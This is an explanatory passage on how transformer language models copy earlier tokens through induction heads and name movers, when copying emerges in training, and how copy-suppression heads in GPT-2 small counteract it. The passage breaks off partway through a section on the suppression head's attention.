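# Copying and Copy Suppression in Language Models

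## How does a language model copy a token?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. To write, it picks a piece, appends it and predicts again. Part of this job is easy because names, legal phrases and lines of computer code recur. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model could rely on such repetition in a standard body of training text. At 31.7% of positions, it could have predicted the next piece correctly by finding an earlier occurrence of the current piece and repeating what followed it.

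Copying gives the wrong answer in other cases, such as when a model should supply the French for "dog". Copying therefore competes with other ways of predicting the next word, and some components of trained models counteract it. Much of what researchers know about this competition comes from small and mid-sized open models, whose internals outsiders can inspect. These models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly every current language model, and copying in a transformer is mechanical enough to trace step by step.

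### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this field often study, has 50,257 entries. A word can split differently depending on whether it has a space in front. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is a single token with a space in front but splits into "R" and "alph" right after an opening quotation mark. To repeat the name there, a model has to copy it in two steps, writing two tokens that both differ from the original one.

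At each position in the text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token on the list. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total. Suppose a text reads "The heron landed. The heron" and, for simplicity, only three tokens could follow. The right-hand columns show the effect of a copying component adding 2 to the logit of "landed".

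| Candidate | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Logit with copying | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| landed | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 3 | 70.5% |
| was | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 2 | 25.9% |
| flew | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 0 | 3.5% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave them unchanged in probability, and a difference of 2 always makes the token with the higher logit about 7.4 times as likely as the other. This is why researchers often report the logit difference between the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

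### The residual stream

The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. In the largest GPT-2, this list is 1,600 numbers long. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position and passes through a stack of layers, 48 in this model and 12 in GPT-2 small, the smallest version. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits.

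A layer contains several attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small) and usually a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so anything the model copies from earlier in the text has to pass through at least one of them.

Because components add their outputs together, one can split a token's final logit into shares and measure how much a particular head contributed directly to the logit for "landed". The split is slightly approximate because most models rescale the vector just before the unembedding. It also leaves out the head's indirect contribution, which comes from changing the input to later layers.

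### The two circuits of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues, a group at the AI company Anthropic, showed that an attention head does two separable jobs.

The query-key circuit determines which positions the head reads from. The head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. A head that puts a weight of 0.9 on an earlier position "attends" to that position.

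The output-value circuit settles what the head then writes. It applies the same fixed transformation to the vector at every position and adds the results together in proportion to the attention weights:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The query-key circuit affects the head's output only by determining the attention weights $A$.

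In a model with one layer and no MLP, multiplying the output-value matrices with the token encodings and the unembedding gives a table with a row and a column for every token, about 2.5 billion entries in all. Each entry gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of another, and the diagonal gives each token's effect on its own logit. An output-value circuit copies a token if the token's diagonal entry is positive, meaning that attending to the token raises its own logit.

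The table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect by hand, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it using its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table is a mixture of tokens whose logits the circuit changes in the same proportions as the mixture itself. If its eigenvalue is positive, the mixture promotes itself. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads. However, positive eigenvalues imply copying only on average, because the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries. A circuit can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

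Copying in a one-layer model is crude because the query-key circuit can check little more than whether an earlier token would be a plausible successor to the current one. The separation of the two circuits also causes odd errors. A head that learns to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay" must also give some support to "keep … in bay", because its output from attending to "keep" is the same in both cases.

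### The induction circuit

A model with two layers can do much better by checking what followed the current token last time. A component called the induction head does this, and it depends on a simpler head in an earlier layer. For example, some models split the bird name "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing" (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*). Suppose the text so far ends with "waxwing or w", and the model has to predict what comes after the second "w" token.

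| Position | Token | Label from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | (none) |
| 2 | ax | comes after "w" |
| 3 | wing | comes after "ax" |
| 4 | or | comes after "wing" |
| 5 | w | comes after "or" |

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. It copies that earlier token into the current position's residual stream, in a part of the vector that doesn't interfere with the token already encoded there. The right-hand column of the table lists the copied tokens. Position 2 now encodes both its own token, "ax", and the one before it, "w".

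In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 5 from the current token, "w", and its keys from the labels. The query matches the key at position 2, so nearly all the attention goes there. A common misunderstanding is that it goes to position 1, where the other "w" is. The output-value circuit then uses the token at position 2, "ax", not the label, and raises that token's logit. Once the model has written "ax", the same procedure at position 6 finds the label "comes after 'ax'" at position 3 and promotes "wing".

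This mechanism works on strings the model has never seen because it doesn't rely on a stored list of word pairs. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads in the small models of Elhage and colleagues attend to the first token and write almost nothing to the residual stream.

Two layers are necessary because the "ax" at position 2 and the "w" at position 5 initially have nothing in common for a query to match. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and found the whole mechanism in its weights. The lower layer's matrices link each position to the one before, the upper layer's link the current token to the token the lower layer fetched, and the output matrix passes on what the upper layer found. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which used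 continuous vectors instead of words, single-layer models failed and two-layer models split the work between their layers in the same way.

The circuit can also work in at least one other way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this in GPT-2, which adds a code for each position to the residual stream. An early head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position code. The induction head then shifts this code forward by one and attends to the resulting position. Both circuits produce the same behaviour, which is a good reason to define induction heads by what they do.

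### How to recognise an induction head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, grammar and common phrases don't help predict them, so the model can only guess the first time through the sequence and can do better on the repeat only by copying.

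Şahin and colleagues give the usual formula for prefix matching. Draw $s$ random tokens, show them twice (leaving off the last one the second time), and average the attention that each token in the second pass pays to the successor of its twin:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

With four tokens the sequence is $r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4 r_1 r_2 r_3$. Position 5 repeats the token at position 1, so the head should attend from position 5 to position 2, and similarly from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. If the three attention weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8. A perfect induction head would score 1.

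Heads with high scores are easy to find. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, against roughly 0.011 for a random head. The number of induction heads in a model depends on the cutoff. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head above 0.3 and finds 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to rank in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying, and only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Meta, qualify. About 51 heads are in the top 5% on each score, so two or three would qualify by chance if the scores were unrelated. The actual overlap is larger than that but still small, so many heads with the right attention pattern evidently do little direct copying.

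Olsson and colleagues found similar evidence in a model with 13 billion parameters. A head that repeats text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying (on a scale from −1 to 1). Another head, which attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. This head finds the right word, but later layers mostly determine the output token, much as with the concept induction heads that copy a word's meaning instead of its tokens.

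### Copying the right name

Induction heads are only one family of copying heads. The best-studied others come from a task in which the text contains two names the model could copy, and only one is correct. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had GPT-2 small continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called the "indirect-object task".

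Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name's average probability was only 49%, however, so much of the probability went to tokens that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model, probably because a right answer there must have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary.

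The induction rule can't solve this task because the current token is "to", and the sentence has no earlier "to" followed by the answer. Wang and colleagues traced the answer to a circuit of 26 heads that, in effect, finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

At the second "John", a few heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. Two of them are induction heads in an unusual role, because the circuit uses their output to locate the duplicate instead of to copy a token. At the end of the sentence, four other heads read this information and alter the queries of the name movers, the heads that do the copying, so that they attend less to "John". The main name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero), and they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average.

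To check that name movers copy, Wang and colleagues fed names directly into each head's output-value circuit, as if the head had attended perfectly to that name, and looked at which logits rose most. For all three heads, the name itself was among the top five over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So name movers and induction heads have much the same kind of output-value circuit. They differ in their query-key circuits, which select the token to copy.

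Knowing how the model selects a name makes it easy to write prompts that cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, so both names were repeated. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

### Logit lens, ablation and patching

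Claims about which component copies what rest largely on three techniques, and each can mislead.

The logit lens applies the model's final unembedding step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In one example, the prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and ended just before "plasma" was repeated. GPT-2 correctly predicted the word, but it ranked first only in the very last layers. The lens can show that a layer's output resembles a prediction, but it can't show that later layers use that output. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the leading token, and that important information may never appear as a top-ranked token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the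 logit lens produces no plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what gets worse. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual output, so this can produce a state that never occurs in normal operation. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they replaced the output with an average over similar sentences with unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs there but removes which name it is. It also helps to compare the effect with that of removing other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences when their induction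 heads were removed, while removing the same number of random heads made little difference.

A large drop is therefore decent evidence that the model needs a component, but a small drop is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) quantifies this kind of compensation more generally. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

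Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and inserts an internal state from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Inserting a state from the working prompt into the corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different answers if two heads do the same job, because restoring either head may be enough, while corrupting only one may leave the behaviour intact. The results also hold only for the chosen pair of prompts, and an inserted state can be as unnatural in the new run as a state set to zero.

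Feucht and colleagues used patching to test individual heads for copying. They took a random sequence that repeats, replaced its first half so there was nothing to copy, and pasted in one head's output from the run on the original sequence. If this raised the probability of the original sequence's next token, that head was carrying the token. In Llama-2-7b, the size of this effect correlated at 0.63 with how strongly a head attends to the token it should copy, so attention is a useful guide to copying but leaves much of the effect unexplained.

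Wang and colleagues found the name movers with a narrower version, path patching, which lets the inserted state reach the logits directly but not through other heads. Corrupting head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary", while corrupting 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are negative heads, which attend to the right name, as name movers do, but lower its logit.

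## When in training does copying appear, and what brings it about?

A model's weights start out random, so none of the heads described above exist at first. During training, the model predicts the next token at each point in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Researchers have tested copies of models saved during training, called checkpoints, and found that induction heads form early and quite suddenly.

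### The early jump

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, measured in nats. Early in training, the gap was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4, so the model typically gave the right token 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The gap then stayed at that level for the rest of training and was about the same in small and large models.

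Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The average loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly fell faster. This average covers every sort of token, so a visible bump means many predictions changed at once. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had neither the bump nor the rise.

Individual predictions changed as one would expect from copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". So copying caused errors as soon as it appeared, and the heads that counteract such errors form only later.

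### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads cause most in-context learning, meaning any improvement in predictions that comes from the prompt and not from a change in the weights. Two experiments gave good evidence for this in small models. In one, they changed the architecture so that each key also contained some of the previous position's key, which lets a single layer do what an induction circuit does. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier in training than they had without the change. In the other, they removed the induction heads from models without MLPs, and almost all the gain from context disappeared.

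For large models, their only evidence was that the changes happened at the same time, sometimes based on as few as 15 checkpoints. They also pointed out that models may instead be learning at this moment to combine layers in general, with induction heads as just one result.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises (20 random tokens, then the same 20 again) into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, while keeping the total computation fixed. The exercises made induction heads more active but hardly changed the models' scores on standard tests that give a few solved examples in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the best variant averaged 24.3 on these tests, compared with 24.2 for the model trained without exercises. At that size, the model without exercises did best on simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word.

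Removing the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer still did more harm than removing random heads. Induction heads evidently contribute to learning from examples, but making them more active doesn't by itself improve that learning. The disagreement is also partly about what to measure, because a lower loss at the 500th token is not the same as solving a new task from three examples.

### Why copying is an easy gain

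Before it can copy, a model can lower its loss by learning which tokens tend to follow which. This takes a lot of examples, since the model has to learn each common pair separately. The induction rule works for all of them at once without storing any.

The copying rule also predicts the next token correctly at nearly a third of positions in ordinary text, so a model has many chances to use it. Splitting words into pieces adds to these chances, because a rare name becomes a fixed sequence of tokens, and copying can predict most of that sequence after its first appearance.

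Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much repetition is enough. They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and varied two properties. Frequency is how often the current token has already occurred in the passage with some other token after it. Reliability is how often that same token then follows again. After training 60 small models on different combinations, they fitted a boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that didn't:

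$$\text{reliability} \approx 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The heads need a reliability of about 37% when the frequency is 10%, and about 89% when it is 1%. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency, which makes sense because an induction head can use a repeated token only if the token after it repeats too.

Repetition alone was not enough, however. Aoyama and colleagues ran further experiments on fully synthetic text in which the underlying choice of each token did not depend on the token before it. No head learned the induction attention pattern, even with both properties set to 90%.

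### Why it arrives suddenly

Copying is useful, but models have difficulty learning it gradually because the parts of the circuit are nearly worthless on their own. An earlier head labels each token with the one before it, which only helps if a later head looks up those labels. The later head finds almost nothing until the earlier head has written the labels.

Muşat and colleagues worked out how training gets past this obstacle in a simplified two-layer model. The prompt lists N items, each followed by its label, then repeats one item and asks for its label. Three numbers accounted for the induction head: the strengths of the first layer's attention to the previous position, the second layer's matching, and the final output. All three start at zero, so attention is at first spread evenly over the prompt.

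The output strength rises first. Evenly spread attention returns an average of everything in the prompt, which includes a little of the right label, so passing it on lowers the loss slightly. This rise takes time proportional to N.

The second layer learns to match next. The untrained first layer also averages its inputs, so every label's position already contains a faint trace of its item. Matching on this trace helps a little, but the learning signal shrinks in proportion to 1/N².

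Attention to the previous position rises last. By then the other two parts can turn any improvement in it into better answers, so it rises quickly. The whole process takes time proportional to N squared, where N is the length of the list, so doubling the length quadruples the time. In this model the second layer starts learning from a very weak version of the first layer's signal, and most of the delay comes from that weakness, so it is slightly wrong to say that the second head has to wait for the first.

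Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found a similar feedback loop with only one attention layer. Their toy model has to find the one relevant token among L and also learn what to do with it. At first the relevant token gets only 1/L of the attention, so the model learns slowly how to use it, and until it can use the token there is little benefit in attending to it more. Progress on either part speeds up the other. With vectors of d numbers, the time needed to reduce the loss by a fraction ε is approximately

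$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,L}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,L\right)$$

As a result, the loss plateaus for a long time and then drops steeply. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same pattern in a small transformer on a synthetic task. The loss dropped as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

Experiments on real language models give direct evidence that attention is the bottleneck. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. The models ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size from different random starting weights. In one test, the models had to finish a string of numbers that the prompt had already shown once in full.

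For a training run that learned the task, researchers took the first checkpoint that answered correctly and the one just before it. They ran the earlier model with the later model's attention patterns in selected heads, leaving its weights unchanged. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the increase in the correct token's probability between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could evidently already use the copied information, and mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right positions.

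### What shifts the date

Aoyama and colleagues also trained ordinary language models on a billion tokens of web text, with different batch sizes (the number of passages per weight update) and passage lengths. A simple formula predicts how many updates it takes for induction heads to start forming. With B passages of C tokens in each update, it is

$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

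Multiplying U by B and C gives the number of training tokens. The examples below follow from the formula.

| Passages per update | Tokens per passage | Updates needed | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 128 | 2,048 | 840 | 221 million |

When each update uses more tokens, induction heads form after fewer updates but more total tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models therefore depends at least partly on how they trained the models.

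Passage length has opposite effects in a lookup task and in ordinary text. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers to look up a value in a list of pairs, and the plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power of 2.25, close to the exponent of 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived. In ordinary text, longer passages reduced the number of updates needed for copying to appear. According to Aoyama and colleagues, a longer passage makes the search harder but also contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens per update. These benefits outweighed the harder search in their experiments, while the lookup task isolates the effect of the harder search.

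Repetition in the lookup task made the ability appear sooner. It appeared up to four times sooner when the queried token occurred several times in the same list, and up to twice as soon when two favoured tokens were queried more often across the training data. Too much repetition was harmful, though, because the models could rely on shortcuts like choosing the most frequent value in the list, which fail when nothing repeats.

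Baherwani and colleagues disagree with Aoyama and colleagues about model size. In Baherwani and colleagues' runs, larger models learned to finish the number string earlier in training on average. All ten runs at each size succeeded for models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some runs of the smaller models never did. The point at which models learned the task also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random start, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found little variation across three runs.

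The most likely reason is that the two groups dated different events. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best head's attention began to follow the induction pattern, whereas Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the right token became the model's top prediction on one prompt, which also requires the copied token to score higher than every alternative. Aoyama and colleagues also found that accuracy rises slightly later than the attention score. If this explanation is right, the first induction head forms at a fairly predictable point in training, but how soon it controls the output depends on the model's size and on chance.

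### Copying among other skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks in open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%. Copying, which they tested with strings like "gTpigTHK", appeared first. Simple pronoun resolution also came early, followed by changing letter case and then changing word forms, such as "run" to "running". Translation and other tasks that need stored knowledge came later, and multistep arithmetic was among the last.

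Models learned skills in a similar order even when their training data differed. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. It dropped to around 0.5 when Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, so the similarity depends on how learning a skill is defined. Their checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, far too coarse to show the early jump. Their results do show that copying precedes translation, and a multilingual training run with finer checkpoints has the same order.

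### A second, later rise

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, report that copying appears much later in training. They trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but accuracy on their copying test was still low at 10 billion and did not surge until about 15 billion. They compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

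The test is demanding. The prompt contains 50 different random sequences, about 900 tokens in total, and ends by repeating the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model has to produce the remaining six tokens without a mistake. If it got each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all six in only 26% of cases.

Olsson and colleagues instead averaged their score over ordinary text, where even a small rise in the right token's probability counts and grammar and meaning also help predict it. Lv and colleagues calculated the same score for their own model, and it settled after about 1.85 billion tokens, long before the surge. Both dates can therefore be right for a single model, since the early one marks when copying begins to help and the late one marks when it becomes reliable without other clues.

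Baherwani and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained models with 160 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. The models learned to complete a repeated word from its first piece, but none learned to finish the longer string. They suspected that their choice of training text was the cause, but too little training could also explain the failure, since Lv and colleagues' models still did badly at 10 billion tokens.

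The comparison with grokking is looser. A grokking network has usually seen its training examples many times, and it is tested on new examples of the same task. Here the model is trained to predict ordinary text and tested on copying random tokens, so there is less reason to expect the two abilities to improve together. Still, some of the methods that speed up grokking also made the surge in copying come earlier. Dropout, which randomly switched off 10% of the attention connections during training, moved it from 15 to 10 billion tokens, and a higher learning rate also brought it forward. Induction heads kept forming in deeper layers after the surge.

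## How does a copy-suppression head work?

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small work against copying by lowering the correct name's logit in the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers because they resemble the name movers in everything except the sign of their output. When the researchers reversed the sign of the two heads' output-value circuits and fed names through them, the input name was among the five most promoted tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

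These heads make the model worse at the task. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their 26-head circuit, the model favoured the right name by about 3.1 logits, or odds of 22 to 1. Without the two negative heads, the difference rose to 4.07, or 59 to 1. It is odd that training produces heads that reliably make the right token less probable. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model hedge, since confident mistakes greatly increase the loss.

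Olsson and colleagues had found something similar on repeated random tokens. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had the attention pattern of an induction head but a negative copying score. Given "Barack Obama" and then a second "Barack", such a head would attend to "Obama" and make it less likely to come next. They listed these heads among their unexplained observations. Their copying score counts only the logits that a head raises, so a negative score meant that the head mostly raised other tokens, but did not measure how much it lowered the attended token's logit.

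In both tasks, the right answer is a token from earlier in the text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argued in *Copy Suppression* that this is why head 10.7 lowers the right answer's score. In their account, the head lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to copy, even when copying is right, as it is in these tasks. Copying is often wrong in ordinary text, and the head helps in those cases.

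### The three steps

McDougall and colleagues define a negative head as one that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens. Copy suppression is one way of doing this, and it has three steps. The text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war", can illustrate them.

1. Prior copying: components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. At "and", they favour "love".
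2. Attention: because the model now predicts "love", the suppression head attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. Suppression: the head writes a vector to the residual stream at "and" that lowers the logit of "love".

In a blog post about the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that removing head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small complete the phrase as "love and love".

A later head can read an earlier prediction from the residual stream. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final residual stream, so a component that favours "love" adds a vector pointing roughly along the unembedding vector of "love". By the second-to-last layer, where head 10.7 is, the residual stream at "and" already contains a good deal of this direction. The head computes its query from that residual stream, and its output points in the opposite direction to the unembedding vector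 of "love".

An induction head's query, by contrast, comes from the current token. Here that token is "and", which has not occurred before, so the query would have nothing to match. The definition also excludes heads that lower a copied token's logit without responding to the prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model in which such a head has no access to the copying head's output.

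The table below uses invented numbers to show how suppression can help. In this example, only three tokens could come next, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5.

| Candidate | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3.0 | 57.4% | 1.5 | 23.1% |
| war | 2.5 | 34.8% | 2.5 | 62.9% |
| hate | 1.0 | 7.8% | 1.0 | 14.0% |

The head leaves the logit of "war" alone, but the probability of "war" rises from 34.8% to 62.9% because probabilities must sum to one. "Hate" gains by the same factor, about 1.8. In general, if a token has probability $p$ and a head lowers its logit by $\delta$, the probability of every other token grows by a factor of

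$$\frac{1}{1 - p\,(1 - e^{-\delta})}$$

So the head can make the right answer more likely without any information about what that answer is. The formula also implies that suppression has very little effect on the other tokens' probabilities unless the model was already giving the copied token a sizeable probability. If "love" had started at 1%, the same push would have multiplied the other probabilities by only 1.008.

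Suppression increases the loss when the copied word would have been correct. In the invented example, the loss falls by 0.59 nats if the next word is "war" and rises by 0.91 nats if it is "love". On the indirect-object task, suppression can hurt or help. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found heads in Pythia models that improve the result by suppressing the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

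### What head 10.7 does in ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues tested their account on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages used to train GPT-2. They replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much the loss rose. Removing the head's direct effect on the logits raised the average loss, normally just over 3 nats, by 0.0102. Removing its effects through later components raised the loss by only 0.0016, so they concentrated on the direct effect.

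The head's usefulness is very uneven. The 5% of positions where it had the greatest effect accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. McDougall and colleagues sampled from these positions and checked three conditions, one for each step:

- Just before the head, a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions, according to the logit lens.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
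- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In 80% of the sample, all three conditions held. The table gives some examples.

| Text so far | Word the head lowered | Actual next word |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess | Adobe | passwords |
| tourist area in Beijing. A university in | Beijing | Northeastern |
| successfully stopped cocaine and | cocaine | alcohol |

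In each case, the word is a sensible guess because it has just come up and fits the grammar. However, the 80% figure covers only the positions where the head is most useful. To find out whether copy suppression is the head's main role overall, the researchers examined its weights and then ran a more elaborate ablation.

### What it writes

The token-by-token table that shows whether a head copies can also show whether it suppresses. McDougall and colleagues calculated it for head 10.7 as

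$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ encodes the attended token, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the MLP in the first layer, $W_{OV}$ is the head's output-value matrix and $W_U$ converts the result to logits. The formula includes the first MLP because later parts of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens mainly from its output. Deleting the original token encodings just after this MLP slightly lowered the average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

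Each column of the table shows how the head changes every logit when it attends to one token. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. In a random table, this would be true of about 0.02% of tokens, since the vocabulary has 50,257. For 98.86% of tokens, the token's own logit was in the bottom 5% of its column.

This calculation assumes that the head attends to a single position, and that the position holds information about only one token. Neither is quite true, so McDougall and colleagues also checked every pair of positions with an attention weight above 10% in a sample of OpenWebText. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most, which is close to the figure from the weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) similarly found that suppression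 scores calculated from the weights of a larger model's heads correlated with the heads' actual outputs, at 0.97 for tokens on their own and 0.71 for tokens in context.

Many of the tokens that the head does not suppress are function words, such as "of", "the", "their" and "to". This is probably because an earlier "the" is little reason to predict another "the", so there is little mistaken copying to correct. Function words also tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than other tokens in GPT-2 small, which may make the model's predictions of them less confident.

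### Other forms of the same word

In 42% of the pairs from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. McDougall and colleagues found that the most suppressed token in these cases was usually another form of the same word. They wrote rules that count two tokens as related if they differ in capitalization, in number (singular or plural) or in having a leading space, if they share a root, or if they come from different ways of splitting one word. These rules covered 90% of the cases.

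| Attended token | Related token the model might have written | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| "prisons" | "prison" | a hyphen |
| "VR" without a space | "VR" with a space | "reality" |
| "keley" | "Berkeley" with a space | "California" |
| "Wrap" | "wrapping" | "sealing" |

A head that lowered only exact repeats of a token would miss many copies. GPT-2 has a single token for "Berkeley" with a space in front but splits the name into "Ber" and "keley" without one, and it treats "Ralph" similarly. When the split form appears first and the name would be repeated after a space, the head has to attend to "keley" and lower the single token for "Berkeley".

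Part of the explanation is that related tokens have similar vectors, so pushing against one also pushes against the other. The average cosine similarity in these cases was 0.520, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. McDougall and colleagues think this similarity doesn't fully explain the effect, which they propose calling "semantic copy suppression". That name is somewhat broader than the evidence supports, because their rules cover forms of a word but not synonyms, and so don't show, for example, that attending to "jail" makes the head suppress "prison".

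### What it attends to

The other half of the account is that the head attends to tokens the model already predicts. McDougall and colleagues tested this with a second table, calculated from the query-key circuit:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

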